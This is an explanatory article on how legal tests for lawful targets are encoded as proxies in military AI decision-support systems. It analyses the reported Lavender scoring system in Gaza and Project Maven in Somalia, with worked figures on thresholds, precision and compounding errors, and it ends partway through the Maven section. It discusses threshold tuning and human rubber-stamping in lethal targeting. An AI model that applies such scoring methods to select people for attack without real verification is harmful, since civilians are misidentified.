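# How legal criteria are encoded as technical proxies in military AI decision support

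## From legal tests to features a machine can detect

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war, including whom and what an armed force may attack. Applying it means deciding whether a person is a civilian or a combatant, whether a building is a "military objective", and whether the expected harm to civilians is "excessive". Armed forces increasingly approach these questions with AI decision-support systems, which is software that informs or recommends a military decision that a person formally makes. Sensors can't detect legal status, so the software works from what sensors and databases do record, such as the outline of a vehicle, the movements of a phone or a label in a file. These serve as proxies, which are measurable features that people use in place of a legal criterion because they think the two are correlated.

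### Decision support in the targeting cycle

Armed forces plan and carry out attacks in a repeating series of steps called the targeting cycle. National doctrines divide the cycle differently, but Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several of them into four phases in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In the first phase, commanders set the overall goals. In the second, staff identify targets, draw up target lists and choose the means of attack. In the third, units find and strike the target, and in the fourth, staff assess how effective the strike was. In practice, the phases overlap and can lead back to earlier ones, and a decision to use force can originate in any of the first three.

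Decision support can be used in every phase, though unevenly. Blanchard and Bruun regard its use in goal-setting as more aspiration than fact so far. In target identification, systems reportedly already nominate and rank targets, for instance by flagging people whose daily habits resemble those of existing suspects. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps choose the munition for a target. Software can also track a target during the mission and help estimate the damage afterwards. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) separates systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets, because a criticism of one often does not apply to the other. The two can still feed each other. For example, an image model's "vehicle" label may become one of the inputs another system uses to label something a "target".

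Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. It operates only in the mission phase, where it carries out decisions that people made in general form beforehand, whereas decision support informs a person who makes the particular decision. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it, while the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. The same hardware can sometimes operate as either kind of system. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which leaves the engagement to an operator in manual mode and engages by itself in "auto-fire" mode.

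How much protection the human step gives is disputed. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) caution that the word "support" presumes the software strengthens the human role, and they find many instances where it appears to weaken it. The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. If an operator approves every recommendation, the decision-support system works much like an autonomous weapon, with only a short delay for approval.

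### The rules

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, which 175 states had ratified by June 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the duty to verify targets likely to be part of customary law, both in civil wars and in wars between states. The duty would then also bind states that have not joined the treaty.

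The Protocol's rules on attack, in outline, are these:

- Distinction (Article 48). The parties must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may aim operations only at the military side. Civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities" (Article 51(3)).
- Military objectives (Article 52(2)). An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. Both halves must hold.
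- Doubt (Articles 50(1) and 52(3)). A person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. An object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, counts in case of doubt as not in military use.
- Proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)). Even against a military objective, commanders must hold back if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
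- Verification (Article 57(2)(a)(i)). Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its objectives are military ones and that no special protection covers them.

A person or object that IHL permits a force to attack, subject to the rules on proportionality and precautions, is a lawful target.

Almost every term in these rules depends on facts that change. A bridge that carries an armoured column today may carry only commuters next month, and whether it is a military objective under Article 52(2) depends on the circumstances at the time. The rules also don't specify how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status. A lawyer can leave that open until a case arises, but if software scores people or buildings, somebody has to set in advance the threshold score above which it proposes them as targets. Setting that threshold is in effect deciding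 how much doubt to tolerate.

Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl write in *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), that militaries may use computer outputs to help identify people and objects, choose weapons or estimate collateral damage. They add that these outputs "can inform but must not replace human judgement" about whether a person or object is a lawful target. This principle leaves open what counts as judgement when the person judging sees little besides the software's output.

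### What counts as feasible

Article 57 requires only those checks that are feasible. The Protocol's negotiators left little guidance on what that word means. According to the ICRC (2021), the talks established only that feasibility should balance humanitarian considerations against the success of military operations. Belgium, Canada and the United Kingdom later stated in their reservations that "feasible" means "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances of the time, including humanitarian and military ones. Two protocols to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopt the same definition. Algeria's declaration, reproduced in the treaty collection of WIPO (the UN's intellectual-property agency), refers to the circumstances and to "the information and means available at the time". Under that wording, better tools can raise the standard, because an army whose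 software can cross-check a target in seconds would find it harder to justify skipping the check.

Wolf turns the balancing into a comparison of two quantities. The humanitarian benefit of a precaution is the number of civilians it saves from death or injury. The military burden includes slower or later operations, extra staff, greater risk to a force's own troops, and real targets that escape. A precaution is feasible, and so obligatory, when the benefit outweighs the burden. Most of IHL does not allow such reasoning. For example, no state may bomb a civilian object on the ground that sparing it would be too burdensome. Wolf adds that even if a precaution is too burdensome to be feasible, the attack without it must still satisfy distinction and proportionality.

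In one of Wolf's worked examples, a more complex proxy would halve a system's errors but take more computing time and delay its use. If two in every ten people the system flags are civilians, the change removes ten mistakes per hundred flags. If only one in a hundred is a civilian, it removes one mistake per two hundred flags, for the same delay and computing time. The precaution may be obligatory in the first situation and not in the second, and nobody can tell which situation they are in without measuring the error rate. Wolf therefore treats establishing that rate as the first precaution. Even then, IHL does not specify how many hours of delay a civilian life is worth, so two commanders with identical figures could reach different answers in good faith.

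### Determinative features and proxies

A legally determinative feature is the fact that makes a person or object a lawful target. In Wolf's example, lawyers have concluded that certain people are lawful targets because they transport munitions for an armed group. Software able to recognise a person transporting munitions for the group would detect the determinative feature itself, so it would flag that person for the same reason that makes them a lawful target.

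A uniform, by contrast, is a proxy for membership of the enemy's armed forces, which is what makes combatants lawful targets, whatever they wear. The proxy works in a war between states that enforce the wearing of uniforms, because almost all members of the armed forces wear one and almost no one else does. Even then it is imperfect, because medics and soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight also wear uniforms, and the law protects them.

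The distinction matters because a proxy adds a second source of error. A system that detects determinative features errs only when it misidentifies a feature. A system that detects proxies can identify the feature correctly and still select the wrong person, because the feature can be present when the legal criterion is not met. In practice, the two kinds of feature are not sharply separated. A camera may detect someone lifting crates, but the system will often have to infer from other signs whether the crates hold munitions and whether the person is carrying them for the armed group. Detecting a determinative feature without such inferences is probably rarer than the example suggests.

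Where fighters wear no uniform and mix with civilians, a single proxy may not be good enough. Militaries can then combine several weak proxies into one score or label, called a composite proxy. Wolf gives an example with invented figures, in which ten features are each only slightly more common among members of an armed group than among other people. Someone with all ten has a 90 per cent probability of being a member. With nine, the probability falls to 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which feature is missing, and with eight it falls to perhaps 70 per cent. Some features count against membership, and in this example being female is enough to lower the probability from 90 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Wolf's recurring example is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scored residents of Gaza in this way.

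Proxies such as the uniform are much older than AI, and so is software that handles them. Wood and colleagues date decision-support systems to the 1970s, when developers built them from intricate decision trees and gradually added expert knowledge. Militaries have long used such tools to detect objects in the sky for air defence, or to work out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that these rule-based systems always give the same output for the same input. People write the rules, which others can read and challenge.

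With machine learning, developers don't have to write the rule. They supply examples, such as records of known members of a group, and the training process finds whatever features separate them from everyone else. The legal criterion enters only through the labels on those examples. The resulting proxy may have no name, and may be a pattern across hundreds of variables that no operator could retrace in the time available. It also reflects the population in the training data. Wolf describes a training set in which the targets belong mostly to ethnic group A and the civilians to group B. The software may learn to treat membership of group A as a sign that someone is a target. If it does, and a force uses it where the civilians also belong to group A, it will flag them. Retraining can keep a model up to date as the enemy changes, but each new version contains a somewhat different proxy, so test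 results for the old version are no longer enough to show that the new one is reliable.

### Five stages and their errors

Wolf divides the path from law to target into stages, and each can put a civilian in danger in its own way.

In the first step, legal qualification, lawyers and commanders decide who or what is a lawful target, either one by one ("this bridge") or as a class ("all active members of armed group X"). If they misapply IHL and qualify a class of civilians as targets, the later steps can work flawlessly and still produce unlawful attacks. Wolf finds little sign that states use AI for legal qualification or plan to.

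A military force then has to choose a method for classifying people. Soldiers may classify people on meeting them, analysts may do it from files, or software may propose classifications for an operator to confirm. Every method has built-in limits, and the force risks choosing one that mistakes more civilians for targets than an available alternative would. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why the AI method must be worse. If the slower human method is more accurate, whether the force must use it depends on feasibility.

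The next step is to choose the features that will serve as proxies. People outside the class of targets may show the same features as people inside it. This step also includes setting a threshold for how many features count as a match, since few real targets show all of them. Suppose that 99 per cent of the people who fully match a composite proxy are lawful targets, but only half of all real targets fully match it. A force that requires a full match wrongly flags few people but misses half of the real targets. If it accepts a match on nine-tenths of the features, it finds more targets but also flags more civilians.

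Wolf uses the phrase "rate of false positives" for two different measures, which can differ widely. The false positive rate is the share of protected persons or objects that the system wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged persons or objects that are lawful targets. Suppose 10,000 people in a population of one million belong to an armed group. A system that flags all 10,000 and 1 per cent of everyone else wrongly flags 9,900 people. Its false positive rate is only 1 per cent, but its precision is about 50 per cent.

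During classification, the software and the operator apply the chosen features to actual people. The software may malfunction and flag someone who does not show the features. The operator is there to catch that error and those caused by a weak proxy, and Wolf describes two ways of doing so. The operator can run a plausibility test, looking at the proposal and some of the data behind it to judge whether it looks right, or can apply a further feature that the software has not used. Either check can fail through haste, fatigue, poor training or automation bias. Operators also reject some real targets, which is a military disadvantage.

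The last stages are identification and location. A force that knows person X is a target must still work out which person in a street is X, and where X is, so it has to choose a method and features again. It can match a face, or it can rely on a proxy such as a particular mobile phone, in which case it may strike whoever is carrying the phone. Established NATO and American procedures contain counterparts to all these stages, but as Wolf notes, they usually need only classification or identification for a given target. A soldier who meets someone in the field has to decide either whether that person belongs to a particular group or whether they are the person on a list, but not both. When software picks people out of records, both decisions are needed, and the errors compound. If classification and identification are each right nine times in ten, and their errors are independent, only about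 81 per cent of strikes will hit a correctly classified person.

### Does the duty to verify cover every stage?

Legal commentary on Article 57 mostly discusses legal qualification, such as whether a bridge is a military objective. Wolf argues that the article's duty extends to all stages. Some authors already list cases of misidentification under it, especially the strike during the Kosovo war on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the attackers mistook for another building. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal likewise said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence, and must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly.

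Wolf argues mainly from the purpose of Article 57, which is to protect civilians. He imagines a factory that lawyers have carefully and correctly qualified as a military objective. To protect the pilots, the commander orders the attack from very high altitude, where the crew cannot tell the factory from similar civilian ones, and they bomb the wrong building. If the duty to take precautions covered only qualification, a commander could lawfully undo the lawyers' work by identifying the target carelessly. Because a failure at any stage can kill civilians, Wolf concludes that Article 57 requires all feasible precautions at every stage.

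This is hard to dispute for identification. The choice of features is more difficult, because Article 57(2)(a) addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the people who select features or label training data may have finished their work years before anyone plans an attack. Blanchard and Bruun observe that decision-support systems, like autonomous weapons, can cause choices about target types to be made earlier, during design and development. One reply is that a commander who adopts a system also adopts its proxies, and so must do what is feasible to learn how well they perform. The duty then depends on whether the developers measured performance and passed on the results, which falls partly under a separate duty, in Article 36, to review new weapons before use.

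### Four tasks

The stages run from a target's legal category to its location. Work on the proxy itself involves four tasks that span these stages.

| Task | What it involves | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Deciding which legal criterion is at stake and which proxy will stand for it | Legal qualification; choice of features |
| Configuration | Setting data sources, weights, thresholds and display for a particular operation | Choice of method; setting the threshold during the choice of features |
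| Validation | Testing, before use, whether the proxy tracks the legal criterion well enough under the expected conditions | After the choice of features and before classification; again before identification and location |
| Evaluation | Checking, during and after use, what the proxy did in practice | Classification; identification and location; the assessment phase after an attack |

Identification requires all four tasks, just as classification does, because a phone used to identify a person is a proxy, like a score used to indicate membership.

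Evaluation fits the stages least well because the stages end once the force has located its target. The targeting cycle has an assessment phase, but staff usually use it to check whether the strike had the intended effect, so a destroyed house can count as a success regardless of who lived there. To evaluate a proxy, staff need ground truth, the best available record of what the person or object really was. That record may be hard to get after an air strike in territory the attacker does not control.

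Machine learning also changes who formulates the proxy. In a rule-based system, the person who formulates it writes it down, but in a learned system much of that decision passes to whoever assembles the training data and decides which past cases count as members of the armed group. An analyst who labels a civilian police officer or a fighter's relative as a member changes the working definition of a target, perhaps without knowing it, and a lawyer reading the legal qualification would not see the change.

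## Lavender: scoring people as members of an armed group

The best-known reported case of a learned proxy for membership is Lavender, which the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has used in the search for members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in the Gaza Strip. Most public information about it comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The IDF rejects much of their account and says Lavender is only a database.

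### What the officers described

The officers say that a change of policy created the need for the software. In earlier wars, the army had marked only senior commanders for killing in their homes. For each man, officers cross-checked by hand the evidence that he held a senior post, and found out where he lived and when he was home. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided that every operative of Hamas's military wing was a target, whatever his rank. That meant tens of thousands of people, including junior operatives whom Israel had not routinely tracked.

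Developers trained Lavender on data about known operatives to identify features they shared. The software then looked for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. People above a threshold became potential targets, 37,000 of them at the peak. The article takes examples of such features from a book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book never mentions Lavender, so these examples illustrate the method but may not be Lavender's actual inputs.

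In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their legal analysis of Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) identify the technique as positive-unlabelled learning. The training data contain some confirmed members, and everyone else is unlabelled, meaning nobody has established whether they are members or civilians. The software then scores each person by statistical similarity to the confirmed members. This is a problem if the aim is to find junior operatives, because the confirmed members are people the army already knew about, and they may behave differently from junior operatives. The training data also cannot be used to measure how often the software flags civilians, because they contain no confirmed civilians. That requires investigating a sample of people separately.

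According to the officers, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. For junior targets, the only check of the person still required was whether the target was a man, on the assumption that the military wings have no women. Officers could often tell this from a voice. One officer, B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had no value "apart from being a stamp of approval".

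The staff drew their sample from people Lavender had flagged, so the 90 per cent figure measures precision. Even without sampling error, it would not show how many members the software missed or what share of Gaza's civilians it flagged. It is also unclear what the staff were checking for. +972 Magazine describes the result once as affiliation with Hamas and once as membership of its military wing, which are different because Hamas also ran Gaza's government. If the figure refers to the military wing and held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not members.

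Some officers defended the method. One said that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant, so the army accepts the software's margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. It is reasonable to compare the two, since the alternative to a flawed proxy may be a vengeful analyst, but the comparison requires an error rate for the older manual method, and none of the officers gave one.

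### What the IDF denies

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using AI to pick out members of terrorist groups or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist". In a longer statement published that June and last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that appearing in it is not enough on its own to make someone a target. According to the statement, an analyst must examine the intelligence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides on the strike after weighing the harm to civilians in that case.

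Lawyers who defend the practice make a similar argument. Wolf reports that Gal Dahan and Tal Mimran think one should look at the whole targeting process, in which the army verifies targets just as it would without AI. Wolf also quotes Michael Schmitt as saying that an analyst could do the same task by hand, though usually more slowly and less comprehensively. This argument seems right as a matter of law. A weak proxy need not harm anyone if it is used only to choose which file an analyst opens next. Woodcock and Rehak conclude that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of IHL, but they are judging a process in which a score above the threshold makes someone a target.

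The legal argument depends on whether the independent examination took place. The IDF's statements mostly describe what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did during some weeks in late 2023. Both accounts could be true if commanders relaxed the directives or officers ignored them. Figures on how long analysts spent on each target, or how many targets they rejected, would help settle this, but the IDF's statements include none.

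The denial that the army predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, footage of which +972 Magazine obtained, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that the army had used it in May 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, and added that people make the final decisions. The system may not have been Lavender, but it certainly scored people. The IDF says that Habsora, its system for buildings, known in English as the Gospel, suggests objects for analysts to investigate, but it does not acknowledge that Lavender makes such suggestions.

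UPI (2024) also objected that Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of supposed Hamas members would in effect be a list of potential targets. The IDF answers that an entry still needs confirming. In *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), Christopher Elliot notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

Later reporting supports the officers, but not all of it is independent. The Guardian's April 2024 report used accounts that +972 had shared with it (Fortune, 2024). *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), a documentary presented in September 2026, is based on interviews with 24 soldiers. According to Time Out, one of them designed the algorithm that Lavender used to detect Hamas operatives through their phones. However, Abraham also wrote the original article and had already published some of the film's testimony.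 The best separate confirmation comes from Goodfriend in the London Review of Books, whose own sources said that Lavender, the Gospel and a tracking tool called "Where's Daddy?" were in wide use across Gaza. Those sources are also unnamed and could overlap with Abraham's.

Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the Israeli military's digital tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. But *Gaza*, its release on the same research, says it could not document when and where the army used the tools, or how far the army combined them with other methods. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully test the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. The army very likely built software that scores people by their resemblance to known militants, but the figures of 37,000 targets, 90 per cent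 and 20 seconds all rest on anonymous testimony to one reporter.

### Who counts as a member

Under the IDF's stated criterion, a person is a lawful target if he is a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or if he directly participates in hostilities. The IDF presents this as the rule that all law-abiding countries follow, but those countries disagree on what it means. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the two main readings.

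The International Committee of the Red Cross published the narrower definition of membership in 2009. Under this definition, people become members of an armed group, and lose their protection from attack even when they are not fighting, only if they take on a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in hostilities. Everyone else who helps the group remains a civilian, and an enemy may attack them only while they are directly participating in hostilities. An act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause sufficient harm, would cause that harm directly, and is connected to the fighting between the parties.

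The US Department of Defense's 2015 *Law of War Manual* takes a wider view. It treats all members of an armed group as targetable, including those in supply and support roles. It also extends direct participation in hostilities beyond combat to conduct that substantially helps the enemy sustain combat operations.

Krebsbach, a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, prefers the wider reading because it treats the two sides alike. An enemy may attack a state's army cook or supply clerk at any time, so he sees no reason to protect someone who does the same job for an armed group, especially one whose fighters hide among civilians. He would ask whether, in all the circumstances, a person does formally or continuously what a member of a state's armed forces would ordinarily do. But membership is much harder to establish for an armed group within a movement that also runs ministries and a police force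 than for a regular army, which has a roll and uniforms. A wide definition is therefore more likely to include people who only work or live near the group.

Software that learns from examples has to be given one reading or the other. If an analyst labels a man who keeps the military wing's accounts as a member, the model learns the American reading, and if the analyst does not, it moves closer to the Red Cross's. One of the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who used to belong but has left, is an operative. Analysts answer these questions when they label the training data, whether or not a lawyer considers them.

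A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, applying it to employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, for example. If so, the label was wider than both the American reading and the IDF's own criterion, unless those people also served in the military wing. Civil defence workers communicate much as other civilians do, so a model that learns from them will also give higher scores to many people outside the training set with ordinary patterns of calls and contacts. The officers did report that Lavender flagged police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives.

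### How weak features become a score

Ten weak features can together give a 90 per cent chance of membership, as in Wolf's invented example. The following numbers, also invented, show how.

Assume a population of 2.33 million that includes 30,000 members, and ten features that occur independently of one another, each present in 60 per cent of members and 31 per cent of everyone else. A single feature raises the chance that someone is a member only from 1.3 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. But the rates multiply, so the share with all ten features is 0.6 to the tenth power among members, or about 181 people, and 0.31 to the tenth power among non-members, or about 19 people. Members therefore make up 91 per cent of the 200 people with all ten features. Among people with exactly nine, they make up 74 per cent, close to the 75 or 80 in Wolf's example.

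The difficulty is that the full match finds only 181 members out of 30,000. To find more, the force has to lower the threshold:

| Features required | Members flagged | Members missed | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 181 | 29,819 | 19 | 91% |
| At least nine | 1,391 | 28,609 | 438 | 76% |
| At least eight | 5,019 | 24,981 | 4,641 | 52% |
| At least seven | 11,468 | 18,532 | 29,586 | 28% |

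Each reduction in the threshold adds more non-members per extra member than the one before. Lowering it from eight features to seven adds about 6,400 members and 25,000 other people, or nearly four non-members for every extra member. A real system would use far more features, some of them much stronger, so its figures could be much better, but lowering its threshold would still add non-members along with members.

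The officers said Lavender's threshold varied. "In a day without targets," B. recalled, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and he said superiors were shouting for more. At times, he said, the lower threshold also brought in police officers and civil defence staff. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, describes the same pressure at the top, citing a published account in which the prime minister was told two days into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets and asked why it was not 5,000. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000, a total that covers targets of every kind.

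This affects how far the 90 per cent figure can be relied on. The staff measured it on one sample, and the officers do not mention measuring it again after the threshold changed. Lowering the threshold also adds people who are less likely to be members than those on the list as a whole. In the table, precision is 52 per cent at a threshold of eight features, but only 46 per cent among people with exactly eight. An analyst who looks at one file at a time cannot see this. Ben Daniel has a point when he argues that examining thousands of attacks one by one reveals little about their overall result, though his article is a polemic and its claims about intent go well beyond what a threshold can prove.

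A fixed threshold can also flag more civilians when the population changes. The officers said that Gazans changed phones all the time during the war, and most of them had to leave their homes. Suppose that two of the ten features are a new phone and a new address, and that everyone now has both. The software still requires all ten features, but only eight now help distinguish members from other people. It flags 504 members and 196 others, so precision falls from 91 to 72 per cent and the number of wrongly flagged people rises tenfold.

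### What a 1 per cent error rate means

Low error rates are misleading because members of an armed group are rare in the general population. In the same population of 2.33 million, a much better system might detect 90 per cent of the 30,000 members, with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The figure of 30,000 is compatible with the IDF's statement that Hamas has "tens of thousands" of militants. The system would correctly flag 27,000 members, but it would also flag 23,000 of the 2.3 million other residents. Its precision would be 54 per cent, meaning that nearly half of the people on its list would not be members.

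To reach 90 per cent precision with the same rate of detection, the system could wrongly flag at most 3,000 people, a false positive rate of about 0.13 per cent. That is not impossible, since the reported figures for Lavender, taken at face value, imply a similar rate: 3,700 wrong flags would be about 0.16 per cent of non-members. But the system would have to correctly classify 99.87 per cent of non-members, many of whom have relatives, neighbours or colleagues who are members.

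Wolf uses "rate of false positives" for two measures that give very different results here. With 27,000 correct flags, an error rate of 1 per cent of all flags means about 270 people are wrongly flagged, while an error rate of 1 per cent of non-members means 23,000 are. A commander who is told "1 per cent" has to ask which measure is meant.

In this example, the check for sex would remove only some of the errors. If half of the wrongly flagged people were women, removing them would leave 11,500 errors and raise precision to 70 per cent. If the software already took sex into account, few women would be left to remove. Either way, the check would not catch a man flagged by mistake, as the officers also said.

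The legal dispute also changes these results. Suppose that half of the 30,000 members have a continuous combat function and the rest do support work, and that the system detects both kinds equally well. Of the 50,000 flags, 27,000 are right on the American reading but only 13,500 on the Red Cross's, which lowers the precision of the same list from 54 to 27 per cent. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the definition of membership that the reviewers used.

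### A phone for a person, a home for his presence

To strike a person with a high score, the air force also needed a location. According to the officers, the army's surveillance systems linked each marked person to a family house. They said that several programs, including "Where's Daddy?", tracked thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them came home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. One source said that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. The article doesn't explain how "Where's Daddy?" worked, and Wolf notes that it may have helped to identify people as well as locate them.

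The army appears to have used phones as its main proxy for people, but people lose their phones or give them to a wife or a friend. B. said that a target would often give his phone to a son, an older brother or another man, who would then be killed at home with his family, and that most of Lavender's mistakes were of this kind. Many of these were not strictly Lavender's mistakes, because the score may have been correct for the phone's previous owner and the army then mistook the new holder for him. A better membership model would not prevent that. Lavender itself also sometimes wrongly flagged people because their phone had once belonged to an operative.

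The home served as a proxy for the target's presence. This assumes that the army has the right house and that the target is inside both when the alert goes out and when the bomb lands. The officers said that on several occasions the army bombed a home when the target was not there, because nobody had verified the information in real time. Abraham and Szor say this happened "in many cases" but give no count. Their film also features a man who, according to Time Out, had a program that picked out "daddy", "home" and similar words on a 12-year-old's hacked phone. If the words alone were taken to show that the father was home, they were a poor proxy, because a child also uses both when asking when daddy is coming home.

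These errors add to those in the score. If two independent steps are each right nine times in ten, both are right in 81 per cent of strikes. A third such step, the sign that the target is present, lowers that to 73 per cent. When the membership score is right but the target is out, the strike kills only people the army was not aiming at.

The officers said that the army attacked people at home largely because its surveillance made them easier to find there. Most people sleep at home, so a man's house is a fairly reliable guide to where he is at night, but his wife and children usually sleep there too. The army also reportedly applied fixed allowances for civilian deaths when it attacked junior targets. Wolf observes that striking at home would appear to maximise the harm to bystanders, which the separate duty in Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires attackers to minimise through their choice of means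 and methods. According to UN figures cited by +972 Magazine, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half of the total, came from 1,340 families. This is consistent with the officers' account, although the figures can't show which strikes began with a Lavender score.

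## Project Maven in Somalia: judging object detection by its results

Project Maven, an American military AI programme, began with labels for things a camera can see, such as people, vehicles and buildings, whereas Lavender's scores stood for membership of an armed group. American forces have used Maven long enough that outsiders have tried to judge it by its results. In November 2026 Airwars, a British organisation that monitors civilian harm, compared US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven was introduced there.

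### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because drones were collecting more video than its analysts could handle (Lewis and Ilachinski, *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, 2022). Developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, according to the Airwars investigation *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026).

To train a detection model, people draw boxes around objects in many frames of video and label what each box contains. The model learns which patterns of pixels go with each label. On new video, it draws its own boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and the software displays the boxes that score above a threshold. A tracking program then links the boxes from frame to frame so an analyst can follow one vehicle through traffic.

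Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), citing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, puts the detection accuracy of the first generation of models below 30 per cent, and at times below 10, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. "Accuracy" here could mean the share of real objects that the models detected or the share of their detections that were correct. The figures may also not apply to Somalia, because the models' training data included its terrain.

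Google was Maven's first technology partner, but it left in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and the software company Palantir replaced it. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines feeds from drones, satellites, radar and text in one display, and the vision models are one of several inputs. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that in 2025 the head of the US agency that ran Maven said it could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. The Pentagon has since given the system long-term status and funding, and according to Foreign Policy In Focus, the system supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran in 2026.

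### What the label "vehicle" leaves out

Correctly labelling an object as a "person" or "vehicle" does little to establish that it is a lawful target. The label "person" covers every civilian, and most vehicles in most wars are civilian. An analyst must also infer that the vehicle is a military objective, or that the person belongs to an armed force or group or is directly participating in hostilities. The evidence for that inference has to come from elsewhere, such as the object's behaviour, its location or an intercepted call. "Vehicle" may be a decent proxy for a military objective in a column approaching a front line, but it is nearly worthless on a rural road in Somalia.

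In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. During the raid, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi links that detection to the strike on a man named Barakat, whom two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

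If that account is right, the model correctly detected a vehicle. The decision depended on the inference that a vehicle 300 metres from the raid was a threat. Better detection would not have corrected that inference, and if the model had missed the vehicle, nobody might have had to make it. A detector that finds more objects gives analysts more cases to judge, often in the same time.

Developers can also build part of the inference into the software. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* describes Maven and similar systems as able to search surveillance video for activity that resembles past car bombings. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker who had loaded containers of water into his car. The military mistook the containers for explosives. The article suggests that an algorithm may have matched the scene to a car-bomb pattern,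 but says it is impossible to know. An analyst who accepted a label from such a system would be accepting a judgement about hostile use as well as the identification of a vehicle.

### The Airwars comparison

Shabibi's investigation, which Airwars published with The Intercept on 18 November 2026, takes its dates from Manson's book. Manson reports that Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that housed US special forces, in December 2017. Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, the investigation compares all alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts in this table, and the last row is calculated from them.

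| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes in which civilians reportedly died or were hurt | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Airwars also recorded eight injured civilians in the earlier period. According to *Appendix A* (2023), a dataset from a study of the strikes, Airwars's Somalia records draw on American and Somali news media, US military statements, freedom-of-information responses, Somali Twitter, and the work of Amnesty International and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism.

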